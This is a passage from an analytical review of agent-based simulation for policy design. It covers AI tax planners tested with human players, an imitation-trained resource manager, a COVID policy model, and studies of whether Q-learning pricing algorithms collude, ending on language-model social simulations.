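Part of the reason is trade. When the tax on high incomes rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone, so the poorer workers who sell them earn less, even though their own tax rates haven't changed. Saez's formula leaves out this effect. An ordinary regression on the workers' behaviour put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best in this economy with a value of around 3. The team used that value in its comparisons, so they showed the formula at its best. This supports a possibility claim that is useful to economists: where people trade with one another, a standard estimate of elasticity can lead to the wrong taxes.

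The workers also learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which reduced their total tax. Nobody had programmed them to do this. The planner's taxes still outperformed the alternatives.

It would be hard to persuade voters to accept the taxes themselves. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by a member of the AI Economist team, points out that rates in the team's original study exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for some lower incomes.

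### The same taxes with human players

The first version of the paper, which Zheng, Trott and colleagues released in 2020, includes an experiment with people. Americans recruited through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk played five-minute episodes in groups of four and earned more money the higher their utility. They played under four tax systems in random order: no taxes, a version of the US federal income tax, the Saez tax, and a schedule from the AI planner. The random order matters because people got better with practice. The team did not retrain the AI schedule on human behaviour but divided the income thresholds by three because people earned less than the agents.

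| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 58 | 51 |
| Episodes analysed | 51 | 60 |
| Measure | equality × total income | utility, weighted towards the poor |
| AI schedule against no taxes | significantly better | significantly better |
| AI schedule against the Saez tax | about the same | significantly better |

The experiment shows that one schedule found by the planner worked reasonably well in a related game, but it can't confirm the simulated gain over the Saez tax, which was 16% in the 2020 version. The team switched off trading because it couldn't find an interface that people could use easily, yet trade was part of why the AI taxes beat the Saez tax in simulation. The simulated planner could also change its rates every year, whereas people faced one fixed schedule. The team had picked that schedule from those that did at least as well as the alternatives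 in simulation.

The statistics also deserve some caution. To remove episodes with connection problems or inactive players, Zheng and colleagues dropped the 14 of 125 episodes in which the group earned less than 1,000 coins. But total income is part of what they were measuring, so if a tax discouraged people from working, this rule would have hidden some of its worst results. In the first batch, they also counted players who shared an economy as separate observations. The second batch avoids this by keeping groups together and comparing whole groups, but its 68 original episodes amount to only about 17 groups.

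Human players often blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, which the agents never learned to do. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because there was no trade and partly because people expect to benefit from blocking. Players also often earned less utility than the agents, even though the screen showed them how many more houses they could profitably build, which should have brought them closer to the simulation's rational workers.

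People did not adapt as the agents did in the one place where the team could check that assumption. The AI schedule still did well, which is encouraging, but the reason is unclear. It may be robust to different kinds of behaviour, or many sensible taxes may do about equally well in such a small economy. In the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for use in the real world.

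### A pandemic model fitted to real data

The team's next project, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021), used much more data to model the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The learners are the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., which decide how strict to make their restrictions, and a federal government, which decides how much money to pay people. Each tries to maximise a weighted combination of health and economic output.

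The team fitted the model to data up to November 2020 and kept December for validation. When the simulated governments followed the real governments' restrictions, simulated deaths and unemployment stayed close to the real figures until the analysis ended in April 2021. This tests the model's forecasts on new data, but only under the restrictions that governments actually imposed. The team then used the model to evaluate different restrictions.

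Here the argument about co-adapting agents offers little protection, because the citizens don't learn. In each state $i$, the rate at which the virus spreads on day $t$ is

$$\beta_{i,t} = \beta_i^{\pi}\,\pi_{i,t-d} + \beta_i^0,$$

where $\pi_{i,t-d}$ is the strictness of the restrictions $d$ days earlier, and the team estimated the other two numbers from past data. A given level of restrictions therefore always has the same effect, whether it is the first lockdown or the third. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that people may tire of restrictions and comply less. That is exactly the kind of change Lucas warned about.

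In the simulation, the learned restrictions were stricter at the start than the real ones and eased sooner. They led to considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. The federal government's measure of welfare was 4.7% higher than under the real restrictions and payments, and welfare rose in 33 of the 51 states. The comparison favours the simulated governments because they trained on a model fitted to the whole of 2020, while real governments had to act in March with very little information.

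The gains held under most changes to how strongly infections and unemployment respond to restrictions, so the result is less sensitive to errors in those estimates. But the test didn't include citizens whose compliance fades. Trott and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say they do not endorse using the learned policies for actual policymaking.

### Learning a rule on imitations of people

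A group at Google DeepMind instead trained its simulated players to copy people. The forerunner of this work, Democratic AI (2022), had people play a game in which some received more money than others and everyone could contribute to a common fund. The researchers trained networks to imitate the players, including how they voted, and then trained a planner to divide the fund in the way that would win the most votes. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the planner rewarded people for how much they gave relative to what they had, and returned little to those who gave less than about half. New players preferred this scheme to several that the researchers had designed.

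Koster and colleagues applied the method to a resource that can run out. Four players share a pool of up to 200 flowers. In each round, a manager divides flowers from the pool among the players, and each player decides how many to keep and returns the rest. Returned flowers grow by 40%, so the pool can stay full if players keep no more than 29% of what they receive. A player who keeps more earns more that round, but the pool shrinks if everyone does so. Once the pool is empty, it never recovers.

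The simplest managers follow the formula

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where $e_i$ is what player $i$ receives, $R$ is the size of the pool and $c_i$ is what the player returned in the last round. With $w=1$ everyone gets an equal share, and with $w=0$ shares are proportional to what players returned. Suppose that the pool holds 100 flowers and the players returned 30, 10, 0 and 0. The equal rule gives each of them 25. The proportional rule gives them 75, 25, 0 and 0, and the last two can never get back in, because they now have nothing to return.

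Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, an earlier version with a detailed supplement, explain how they trained a better manager:

1. They collected 537 games with human players under a range of rules, including random ones and an early prototype of the learned manager.
2. They trained neural networks to predict how much each player would return, given the current pool, the current offers and what everyone had returned before. The networks have a memory, so they can respond to the history of a game.
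3. They kept four of these virtual players and trained a manager by reinforcement learning to maximise the total that the four kept over 40 rounds.
4. They tested the manager on new groups of people.

The virtual players could learn how behaviour depends on the rule only because the people in the human data had played under different rules. Those rules included the prototype, so the final manager was less novel than a completely new rule would have been. One weakness is that the team picked the four virtual players partly because they kept a lot under the hand-designed rules, instead of picking those that best predicted human games it had set aside.

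The tests on people are much larger than those of the AI Economist, and the team compared whole groups:

| Experiment | Groups per rule | Rules compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | learned, proportional, mixed, equal | players under the learned rule kept about 150% more than under the proportional rule ($p=0.001$) |
| 2 | 40 | learned, simple, proportional | learned and simple both beat proportional, with no significant difference between them |
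| 3 | 80 | retrained, simple | players kept more under the retrained rule ($p<0.05$), but less equally |
| 4 | 40 | retrained, proportional | retrained did better in all three successive games |

In the first experiment, the learned rule also led to less inequality than the proportional rule, with a Gini coefficient just above 0.2 versus just under 0.4. About 60% of games under the proportional rule lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part. Under the learned rule, 65% lasted all 40 rounds, and more than half of those still had all four players taking part. Simulations with virtual players had predicted this pattern well, although the team judged the match mostly by comparing plots.

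### The simple rule

Koster and colleagues found that the learned manager shared flowers fairly equally when the pool was nearly full, but favoured players who returned a lot when it was low. When players returned nothing, it typically excluded them for one to five rounds, then tempted them back with a generous offer.

They turned the main idea into a rule that a manager can explain to players. It uses the same formula as before, but lets the weight on equal shares depend on the pool:

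$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

With a full pool, $w=1$ and everyone gets the same. At 190 flowers $w$ is 0.32, at 180 it is 0.10, and at 150 it is almost zero. Players who return more therefore get more until the pool has almost recovered, and then everyone gets another chance to return flowers. The team chose the exponent by trying many values on the virtual players, which had never encountered this kind of rule, and the predictions were again accurate for people.

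Players clearly preferred the simple rule to the learned one and considered it fairer and easier to understand. But the team had explained to them how the simple rule worked, and had told them only that the learned one aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The explanation may account for some of the preference. The team could have tested this by giving some groups the simple rule with only a statement of its goal.

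The fourth experiment is the most relevant to the Lucas critique, because people had time to adapt. Each group played three games, and players kept more in each successive game under the retrained manager but less under the proportional rule. So experience made the retrained manager work better, at least over three games of about 27 rounds each. Simulations predicted that games under the original learned manager would last 271 rounds on average, but nobody has checked this with people.

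### Training from scratch or imitating people

Agents trained from scratch to maximise reward can respond to any rule, however unfamiliar, but they may respond as no person would. Agents trained to imitate people start from what people actually did, but have little evidence to draw on when a rule is unlike those in their data. Tacchetti and colleagues add that imitating agents can miss a shift from one equilibrium to another. Data from before the shift may contain no sign of it. For example, few people want a telephone when nobody else has one, but almost everyone wants one once enough people do.

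Tacchetti and colleagues also describe a circular problem, which they call a paradox of human-centred design. To find a good rule, researchers need an accurate model of how people behave under it, but they can't build that model until they have seen people live under the rule. One solution is to start with a random rule, record how people respond, train models to imitate them, use those models to learn a better rule, and test it on new people, whose responses go into the next round. After about seven rounds, researchers on one such project had a rule that was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people. Koster and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale when they retrained their manager on data from 990 games.

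Agents that imitate people seem to be a better basis than reward-maximising agents for designing a rule similar to those people have already experienced. Koster and colleagues predicted the results of new rules and then tested the rules on hundreds of groups, while the AI Economist's human players behaved noticeably unlike its agents. This comparison is indirect because the two projects used different games. A fairer test would train reward-maximising agents in the flower game, use them to learn a rule, and compare it with the imitation-based rule on new groups of people.

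Reward-maximising agents are still useful for finding loopholes. People who play for half an hour have little time to discover a trick like shifting income between tax years, and agents trained to imitate them won't discover it either. Real taxpayers have years to look and accountants to help them. A researcher could use the imitating agents to learn a tax rule, then have reward-maximising agents try to exploit it before anyone tests it on people.

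### From the laboratory to the field

In June 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues wrote that this research was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage. Koster and colleagues suggest starting where data exist and mistakes would do little harm, such as managing queues in an amusement park or encouraging contributions to an online community. Trials in such settings would test whether a rule works when people have their own reasons for taking part and can talk to one another or leave.

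Laboratory results offer only limited help in predicting how such a trial would turn out. Koster and colleagues recruited all of their 4,952 participants in Britain and the United States and collected no demographic data, so nobody can calculate how the rule's effect differed by age or income and reweight it for another population. Researchers could instead classify players by how much they return in the first round, when everyone receives the same amount, and measure this in the target population too. Because players in the flower game affect one another, researchers would also need to know how well the rule works for each mix of generous and selfish players in a group of four, and how common each mix is in the target population.

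## Do pricing algorithms that collude in simulation collude in markets?

Petrol stations, hotels and online shops already use software to set prices, so researchers can compare simulated pricing agents with real markets as well as with people in a laboratory. Regulators worry that two firms' programs could learn to cooperate in keeping prices high, at customers' expense, without being programmed to do so. Competition law in many countries would not stop this, because it forbids firms from agreeing on prices but not from arriving at high prices separately.

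### The simulated duopoly

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated the market that most later studies use. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. They set their prices at the same time, and firm $i$ then sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}$$

and earns $(p_i-1)\,q_i$. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. If each firm does the best it can against the other in a single period, both charge 1.473, the competitive price, and earn 0.223. If they maximised their joint profit, both would charge 1.925, the monopoly price, and earn 0.338, which is 51% more. But a firm that charges 1.473 while its rival charges 1.925 earns 0.368 and leaves the rival 0.118. With only these two prices, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma in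 which cooperating means charging the monopoly price.

The algorithms choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each remembers both firms' prices from the previous period and nothing earlier, so there are $15 \times 15 = 225$ possible states. For every state $s$ and price $p$, the algorithm keeps an estimate $Q(s,p)$ of the discounted profit from charging $p$ now and the best-looking prices afterwards. That makes a table of 3,375 numbers. After charging $p$ in state $s$, earning $\pi$ and arriving in state $s'$, the algorithm changes one of them:

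$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\Bigl[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\Bigr].$$

Suppose a firm uses Q-learning with a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.15 and a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.95, and the old entry is 5.0. If the firm earns 0.30 and the best entry in the next state is 5.2, the new entry is $0.85\times 5.0+0.15\times(0.30+0.95\times 5.2)$, or about 5.04.

In period $t$, the algorithm picks a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ and otherwise the price with the highest entry. With $\beta=10^{-5}$, it experiments 37% of the time after 100,000 periods and less than 1% of the time after 500,000. Training ends when no preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reports that training took between about 400,000 and several million periods, and that the firms ended up with 70 to 90% of the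 possible gain from competitive to monopoly profit. Calvano and colleagues still found substantial collusion when they added a third or fourth firm.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, measure prices in the same way with a *collusion index*,

$$\text{CI} = \frac{\bar p - p^{N}}{p^{M}-p^{N}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average price after training, $p^N$ the competitive price and $p^M$ the monopoly price. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. A high value is not proof of collusion, though. The 15 prices are centred halfway between the two benchmarks, so two firms that always picked at random would score 0.5.

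### From high prices to punishment

Calvano and colleagues insisted that collusion "is not simply a synonym of high prices". Economists use the word for prices that firms keep high because each expects the other to retaliate against a cut. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, algorithms that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits raised prices even more than algorithms that did both. Algorithms without memory can't retaliate against a price cut, so those high prices looked like a failure to learn. A firm would soon replace software that failed so badly, and the high prices would end.

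To test whether trained pricing algorithms punish price cuts, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period, then let both algorithms continue. The rival cut its price too, and both prices returned to their old level, typically within five to seven periods. The firm that cut first usually lost more than it gained. Calvano and colleagues concluded that punishment was keeping prices high.

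This is a claim about mechanism, and it applies first to the simulation itself. Researchers have argued about it for six years, even though they can read every number in both tables.

### Undercutting that nobody tries

A Q-learning algorithm revises its estimate for a price only after charging that price. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes let algorithms also update their estimates for every other price, using what they would have earned at each. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that this lowered prices to the competitive level when the agents were short-sighted. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin also attribute the high prices to poor exploration, and later work by Abada and colleagues found no collusion when algorithms experimented enough, according to a review by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*.

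Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that too little experience can produce high prices by itself. Suppose that every entry in both tables starts at zero and that, by chance, both firms charge a high price throughout the experimental phase. Each table's entry for the high price is now positive, while its entry for undercutting is still zero because neither firm has tried it. When experimentation stops, both firms keep charging the high price forever, although neither has ever punished the other. Chica and colleagues give a positive lower bound on the probability of this. The same proof works for the competitive price, so chance during early experimentation can determine which price a market ends up with.

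### Price wars that follow price rises

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, forced trained algorithms to raise their prices and found that price wars followed these rises too. If the dip in prices were punishment for undercutting, a price rise should not trigger it, because the rival gains customers and has nothing to retaliate against. Some of their pairs settled on outcomes worse than competition and punished departures from those. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, saw the same reaction to a forced rise, averaged over 80 trained pairs.

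This result doesn't quite refute the punishment account, because game theory allows a strategy that punishes every departure from an agreed path, in either direction, as Epivent and Lambin accept. But the result does make the algorithms much less like a human cartel, whose members would presumably welcome a rival's price increase.

Den Boer and colleagues criticised the inference from the price pattern more generally. They reduced the game to two prices, which gives each firm four states and $2^4=16$ possible strategies, few enough to check every pair against every possible deviation. With 15 prices, each firm has $15^{225}$ strategies, too many to list. In the two-price game, many pairs of algorithms ended up charging high prices without having learned a collusive equilibrium, and strategies that were not collusive could produce the same dip and recovery after a forced cut. They also found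 that Q-learning could do much worse than a simple alternative, so it is unclear why a firm would use it. They saw "no immediate reason for alarm".

### Firms that choose different settings

In the original experiments, both firms had the same learning settings. Grondin and colleagues held one firm's exploration rate constant and varied the other's, and the high profits that both firms had shared became hard to obtain. A firm that was still learning after its rival had stopped could exploit the rival's fixed behaviour.

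Two firms could restore the symmetry by agreeing on their settings, but that would be an agreement between competitors. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) examines what settings they would choose without one. Each designer picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from ten values each, which gives 1,000 choices per firm and a million combinations. The team ran each combination 40 times for 40,000 rounds. Only one combination was an equilibrium, and it produced noisy prices slightly above the competitive level. Very high prices required designers to choose their settings jointly.

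In Grondin and colleagues' study, collusion required firms to use equal settings, whereas the most collusive combinations in Carissimo and colleagues' study were all unequal. The designs differ in several ways that could explain this. For example, Carissimo and colleagues kept exploration constant and counted the profits that firms lost while learning. In both studies, high prices were less likely when each firm tuned its software for its own benefit.

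### The replies

Calvano and colleagues replied to Asker's group in *Algorithmic Collusion*, where they distinguish *genuine* from *spurious* collusion. According to Chica and colleagues, collusion is genuine when rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious when the algorithms have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano's team says that Asker's algorithms explored mechanically, and that algorithms that explore at random learn genuine collusion. As evidence, they cite how the algorithms responded to forced price cuts and the effect of the discount factor, the weight given to future profits, which should matter if the threat of future losses keeps prices high.

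*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) adds evidence of this kind from a simulated market where demand switches at random between high and low, and both firms can see which it is. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is high. Patient algorithms still kept one constant high price, and any undercut would have reduced a firm's profit on average. Moderately patient algorithms lowered their prices when demand was high, as a well-known theory of human cartels predicts. It would be odd for patience to affect prices in the way this theory describes if the algorithms had reached high prices by accident.

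Another reply concerns exploration that fades away, since real software probably has to keep experimenting as markets change. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) kept exploration constant in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The algorithms then never settle, so Meylahn and Schäfer looked at how much of the time they cooperate. For some payoffs and settings, the algorithms spent more time in cooperative strategies than in defection. The main cooperative strategy was "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise.

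Newer learning methods sometimes produce behaviour that looks more like a cartel's. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained 100 pairs of neural networks in the Calvano market. Their average price of 1.646 was 38% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The networks cut their prices after a rival cut its price and raised them after a rival raised its price, so Epivent and Lambin's objection doesn't apply. But Banerjee designed the inputs and actions with punishment in mind. The inputs include whether the rival has recently cut or raised its price, and the six actions include matching the rival's price and undercutting it by a set amount. This design probably makes a recognisable punishment strategy easier to learn than it would be from raw prices.

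High prices may not need punishment, even among firms that optimise. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied a seller whose algorithm learns to do at least as well as the best fixed price in hindsight. A second seller then draws its prices from a fixed distribution, whatever the first does, so it can't threaten the first. They prove that both can earn a substantial share of monopoly profit and that, under some conditions, neither would gain by switching to another algorithm, so high prices without punishment are not always a mistake that better software would correct.

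### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

Most of the critics had tested different algorithms in different versions of the market. In October 2026 Lopes de Moraes and De Losso brought these tests together. They trained 1,024 pairs in the original market with 15 prices, giving each pair its own seed and two million periods. Then they switched off learning and experimentation and ran every test on the same pairs.

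| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Average collusion index, agents with their training partners | 0.67 |
| Average collusion index, agents from different runs | 0.13 |
| Rival lowers its price after a forced cut | 1,013 of 1,024 pairs |
| Rival lowers its price after a forced rise | 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| All 225 states lead back to the same price or cycle | 914 of 1,024 pairs |
| A forced one-period cut loses money | 946 of 1,024 pairs |
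| Neither agent could do better against its partner | 1 of 1,024 pairs |

The original findings replicated. Prices were high, and in 98% of pairs both firms returned to their previous price or repeating cycle of prices after a forced price cut. The disagreement is about why they returned.

When learning is off, the two tables give exactly one next state for each of the 225 states. Wherever a pair starts, it must eventually reach a state it has visited before, and from then on it repeats itself. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced every pair from all 225 starting states. For 914 pairs, every start led to the same repeating sequence of states, called an *attractor*. Those pairs would have returned to their usual prices after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut doesn't show whether the cut provoked them.

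Training still made a difference. Trained pairs of tables went back to their earlier prices in 99% of trials, while pairs filled with random numbers did so in 70% and took nearly three times as long.

The attractor result removes the main evidence for punishment, but it doesn't rule punishment out. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift also return to cooperation from every state, yet each deters the other from defecting. If they play the two-price game described above, a firm that undercuts once gains about 0.03 immediately and loses about 0.11 in the next period, when both charge the low price. After that they cooperate again.

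The calculation of the best possible deviation is more damaging. Once one firm's table is frozen, its rival faces an ordinary planning problem with 225 states. If $\sigma(s)$ is the price the frozen firm charges in state $s$, the most the rival can earn from that state on satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{p}\Bigl[\pi\bigl(p,\sigma(s)\bigr)+0.95\,V\bigl(p,\sigma(s)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\pi$ is the rival's profit this period and the pair $(p,\sigma(s))$ is the next state. A computer can solve this exactly, with no need to list $15^{225}$ strategies. On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than the agent's learned strategy.

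This is compatible with the finding that a forced cut loses money. The forced cut lasts one period, and then the firm returns to its old strategy. The best plan accounts for the rival's reaction and may keep deviating. During training, the agents stopped experimenting before either could find such a plan. "Genuine" punishment should make every deviation unprofitable, but here it deterred only the simple one-period cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports a related result in which a learner, facing a rival whose collusive strategy was frozen, found by itself a way to exploit that strategy that was more complicated than a single undercut.

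In one of two further tests, agents faced a different opponent, which began by cooperating but would charge the competitive price forever if anyone undercut it. Of the 2,048 agents, 77% undercut it within four periods and never returned to cooperation. An agent that had learned how threats work should not have undercut this opponent. The size of the table doesn't explain this failure, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishing strategies by hand that fit into the same 225 states.

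### Cross-pairing

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cross-paired the agents by making 2,000 random matches between agents from different runs. The average index fell 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134, and in 7% of the matches the agents priced below the competitive level. The index was about as low, at 0.138, in matches between agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price, so the agents did not fail to coordinate only because they were used to different prices.

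Calvano and colleagues had rematched their own agents in 2020, but with learning switched on. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Freezing the agents separates what they learned before the rematch from what they learn after it. Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues had already done this in a version with 20 prices and found that agents with new partners returned to competitive pricing on average. They also found that collusion survived rematching if each algorithm's only input was its own last price, so the dependence on a particular partner comes partly from the design.

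A pricing pattern that two algorithms sustain only with each other can still harm customers, since two petrol stations on the same road may be rivals for decades. Cross-pairing matters most for software that firms train privately before using it, because that software starts out competing against rivals it did not train with.

The audit covers one learning method and one demand specification. It also trained for a fixed number of periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained until strategies were stable. Five pairs trained under the original stopping rule gave similar results, but the gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%, and five pairs is a very small sample. Neural networks might learn real punishment, but nobody has yet run the full set of tests on them. Price levels also depend on the number of prices in the grid. With the same amount of training, the index fell from 0.64 with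 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between the retail and the wholesale price. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they searched each station's records for the kind of abrupt change in pricing that the software would cause. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software was introduced, which makes it more likely that they had found the right stations.

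Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt the software for reasons that also affect its margin. The team therefore relied on whether the headquarters of the station's brand had adopted it. Adoption by headquarters makes a station more likely to get the software, but should have little to do with competition on one particular street. The method fails if headquarters also raised margins in another way, such as by telling all its stations to compete less aggressively.

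| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Station with no local rival adopts | no increase |
| One of two rivals adopts | no increase |
| Both rivals adopt | +28% |

The first result is from the 2021 version of the study by Assad, Clark and colleagues, and the other two are from the 2020 version. The 28% is a rise in the margin, not in the price at the pump. If the margin was 10 cents a litre, customers would pay 2.8 cents a litre more.

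Grondin and colleagues object that stations may have started to forecast demand better when they began using learning software, and that the data can't separate the two effects. The table partly answers this objection. Better forecasts should also help a station with no rivals, but its margin didn't rise. The increase seems to come from the way two programs interact.

That still leaves several possible mechanisms. The programs may have learned to punish undercutting, or may never have discovered that it is profitable. Margins could also rise without any learning if both stations used a fixed rule that matched any price cut within minutes, because neither would gain many customers by cutting. Two competitors might also have bought software from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two of the researchers behind the petrol study, discusses collusion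 among the "spokes", the competitors that a common supplier connects. Such collusion is an old problem in competition law and doesn't require artificial intelligence.

Little is known about the software. Banerjee notes that Assad and colleagues name Pricecast Fuel, which uses neural networks, so the tables in the Calvano market are a doubtful model of it. Bichler and colleagues also find little evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing. Outsiders would need to know what the software maximises, whether it experiments with real customers, and whether it learns at the station or from old data. Price records show only how each program behaved with its actual rivals, so cross-pairing would be very informative, but it requires access to the programs.

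### A century of hourly prices

The time scales also disagree. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that margins at the German stations rose over a couple of years, and that prices there changed about once an hour. If a simulated period is one hour, the comparison looks like this:

| | Periods | Time at one period an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano market, fast convergence | 400,000 | 46 years |
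| Calvano market, typical convergence | 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| Frick's algorithms | 50,000 | 6 years |
| German petrol stations | about 17,500 | 2 years |

The first two rows somewhat overstate the problem, because Calvano and colleagues' algorithms began raising prices long before their strategies stabilized. Still, no petrol station would let a program choose prices largely at random for years.

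Frick used a more modern method, soft actor-critic. It represents strategies with neural networks, so the result of charging one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices. It also learns where to experiment more. In 100 runs in the Calvano market, average profits reached about 30% of the possible gain within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the tests, a one-period price cut was unprofitable, which Frick interprets as learned punishment.

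That figure was already 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. A firm that charges nearly the competitive price has little to gain from a cut, so it can pass this test without having learned to punish. Frick's graphs of punishment include only runs that passed. When Frick repeated the cut for five periods, 83% of the unprofitable deviations stayed unprofitable, which is more reassuring. But Frick did not calculate the best possible deviation, which can make a large difference. In the audit, one-period cuts lost money in 92% of pairs, and in all but one of those pairs at least one agent had a better plan available.

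Frick also mentions a different neural-network method that exceeded 80% of the possible profit gain in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices are set hourly. It charged high prices whatever its rival did, so the fastest method in these experiments reached high prices without punishing its rival.

Firms could avoid the long wait by training their software in a simulation first. But the cross-pairing result shows that algorithms that collude with their training partners mostly stop colluding with strangers. They can relearn, but in the 2020 rematching experiment this took tens of thousands of periods. If each period lasts an hour, 20,000 periods is more than two years. The problem disappears if both firms buy programs that the same supplier trained together, but then the supplier's role may matter more than what the algorithms learned by themselves.

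The apparent match between Frick's six years and the stations' two years is weak evidence. The researcher chooses the length of a period, and we would also expect prices to rise gradually over a few years if human managers were learning to trust a new program.

### Which claims survive

Separate learning algorithms can arrive at prices well above the competitive level without communicating, and several teams have reproduced this with different programs and learning methods. But the claim should state the conditions under which this happens. In the best-studied case, the firms use the same settings, train together, choose from a few prices and gradually stop experimenting.

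The claim that punishment keeps prices high in the original market has failed the most direct tests. The question is still open for neural networks. For the German stations, no one has evidence that could distinguish punishment from the other mechanisms.

The simulations correctly predict the direction of the effect, since margins rose where two programs competed with each other, but they can't be used to predict its size. An index of 0.67 corresponds to a simulated margin 64% above the competitive one, compared with 28% at the petrol stations, and the simulated figure depends on a demand formula that nobody fitted to petrol. A better test would be whether collusion falls as rivals are added, as Calvano and colleagues found in simulation. One could check this by comparing towns with different numbers of stations.

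Not knowing the mechanism weakens policy claims most. Banerjee proposes that a marketplace collect advance orders from buyers and award them to any seller that undercuts by enough, which protects that seller from retaliation. In simulation this removed 47% of the excess price. It works by reducing what a seller loses when rivals retaliate, so there is less reason to expect it to help where firms have never tried undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest disrupting the pairs, for instance by bringing in new competitors, but they point out that algorithms that keep learning may start colluding again. A ban on programs that threaten their rivals would not affect the high prices that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found without threats.

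Competition authorities took up the subject before Calvano and colleagues published their results, which came after 2018 hearings at the US Federal Trade Commission and white papers from the Canadian and British authorities that Calvano and colleagues mention. Bichler and colleagues list later policy papers from France, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Norway and Sweden. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, went further and proposed a change of policy to deal with collusion that no human intended or even knew about.

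The regulatory steps that these studies describe mostly concern human conduct. The British authority found that online poster sellers had used simple pricing programs to carry out an agreement they had made themselves. Grondin and colleagues cite a 2024 brief in which the Federal Trade Commission argues that competitors break existing rules if they use the same pretrained algorithm or agree on its settings. Ye describes a US Senate bill that would prohibit pricing algorithms from using competitors' private data. These measures would apply equally to programs that had learned nothing, so they don't depend on whether Q-learning agents punish each other.

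## Are language-model agents a sounder basis for claims about people?

The trained agents in Clean Up and the pricing markets start with no information about people. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it starts with some information about what people consider unfair, how they treat neighbours who shirk, and what usually happens in well-known experiments. Researchers who use a language model to simulate each person don't have to write a reward function or train the agent for 100,000 episodes.

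### Predicting survey experiments

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for these simulations. The largest test it cites is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, which collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. In a survey experiment, groups of people might read different messages and then answer the same questions. The team had GPT-4 answer as a representative range of Americans would, and used its answers to predict each message's effect. The predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, which equalled or beat that of human forecasters. In the published version, the correlation stayed high for experiments that weren't yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of published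 results can't explain all of its success.

Anthis and colleagues write that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation after an adjustment for measurement error. Elsewhere they call this figure a correlation, which makes more sense because an older model scored −9% on the same scale. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variation. Members of the public scored 0.84, so much of what GPT-4 got right was probably fairly easy to guess. Nobody reported how well GPT-4 predicted the effects that people found hard to guess, and those predictions would be the most useful to science.

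Correlation also ignores scale. A model that predicted every effect to be twice its real size would have a correlation of 1, and GPT-4 did systematically overestimate the effects. The evidence is therefore better for claims about which message will work best than for claims about how well it will work.

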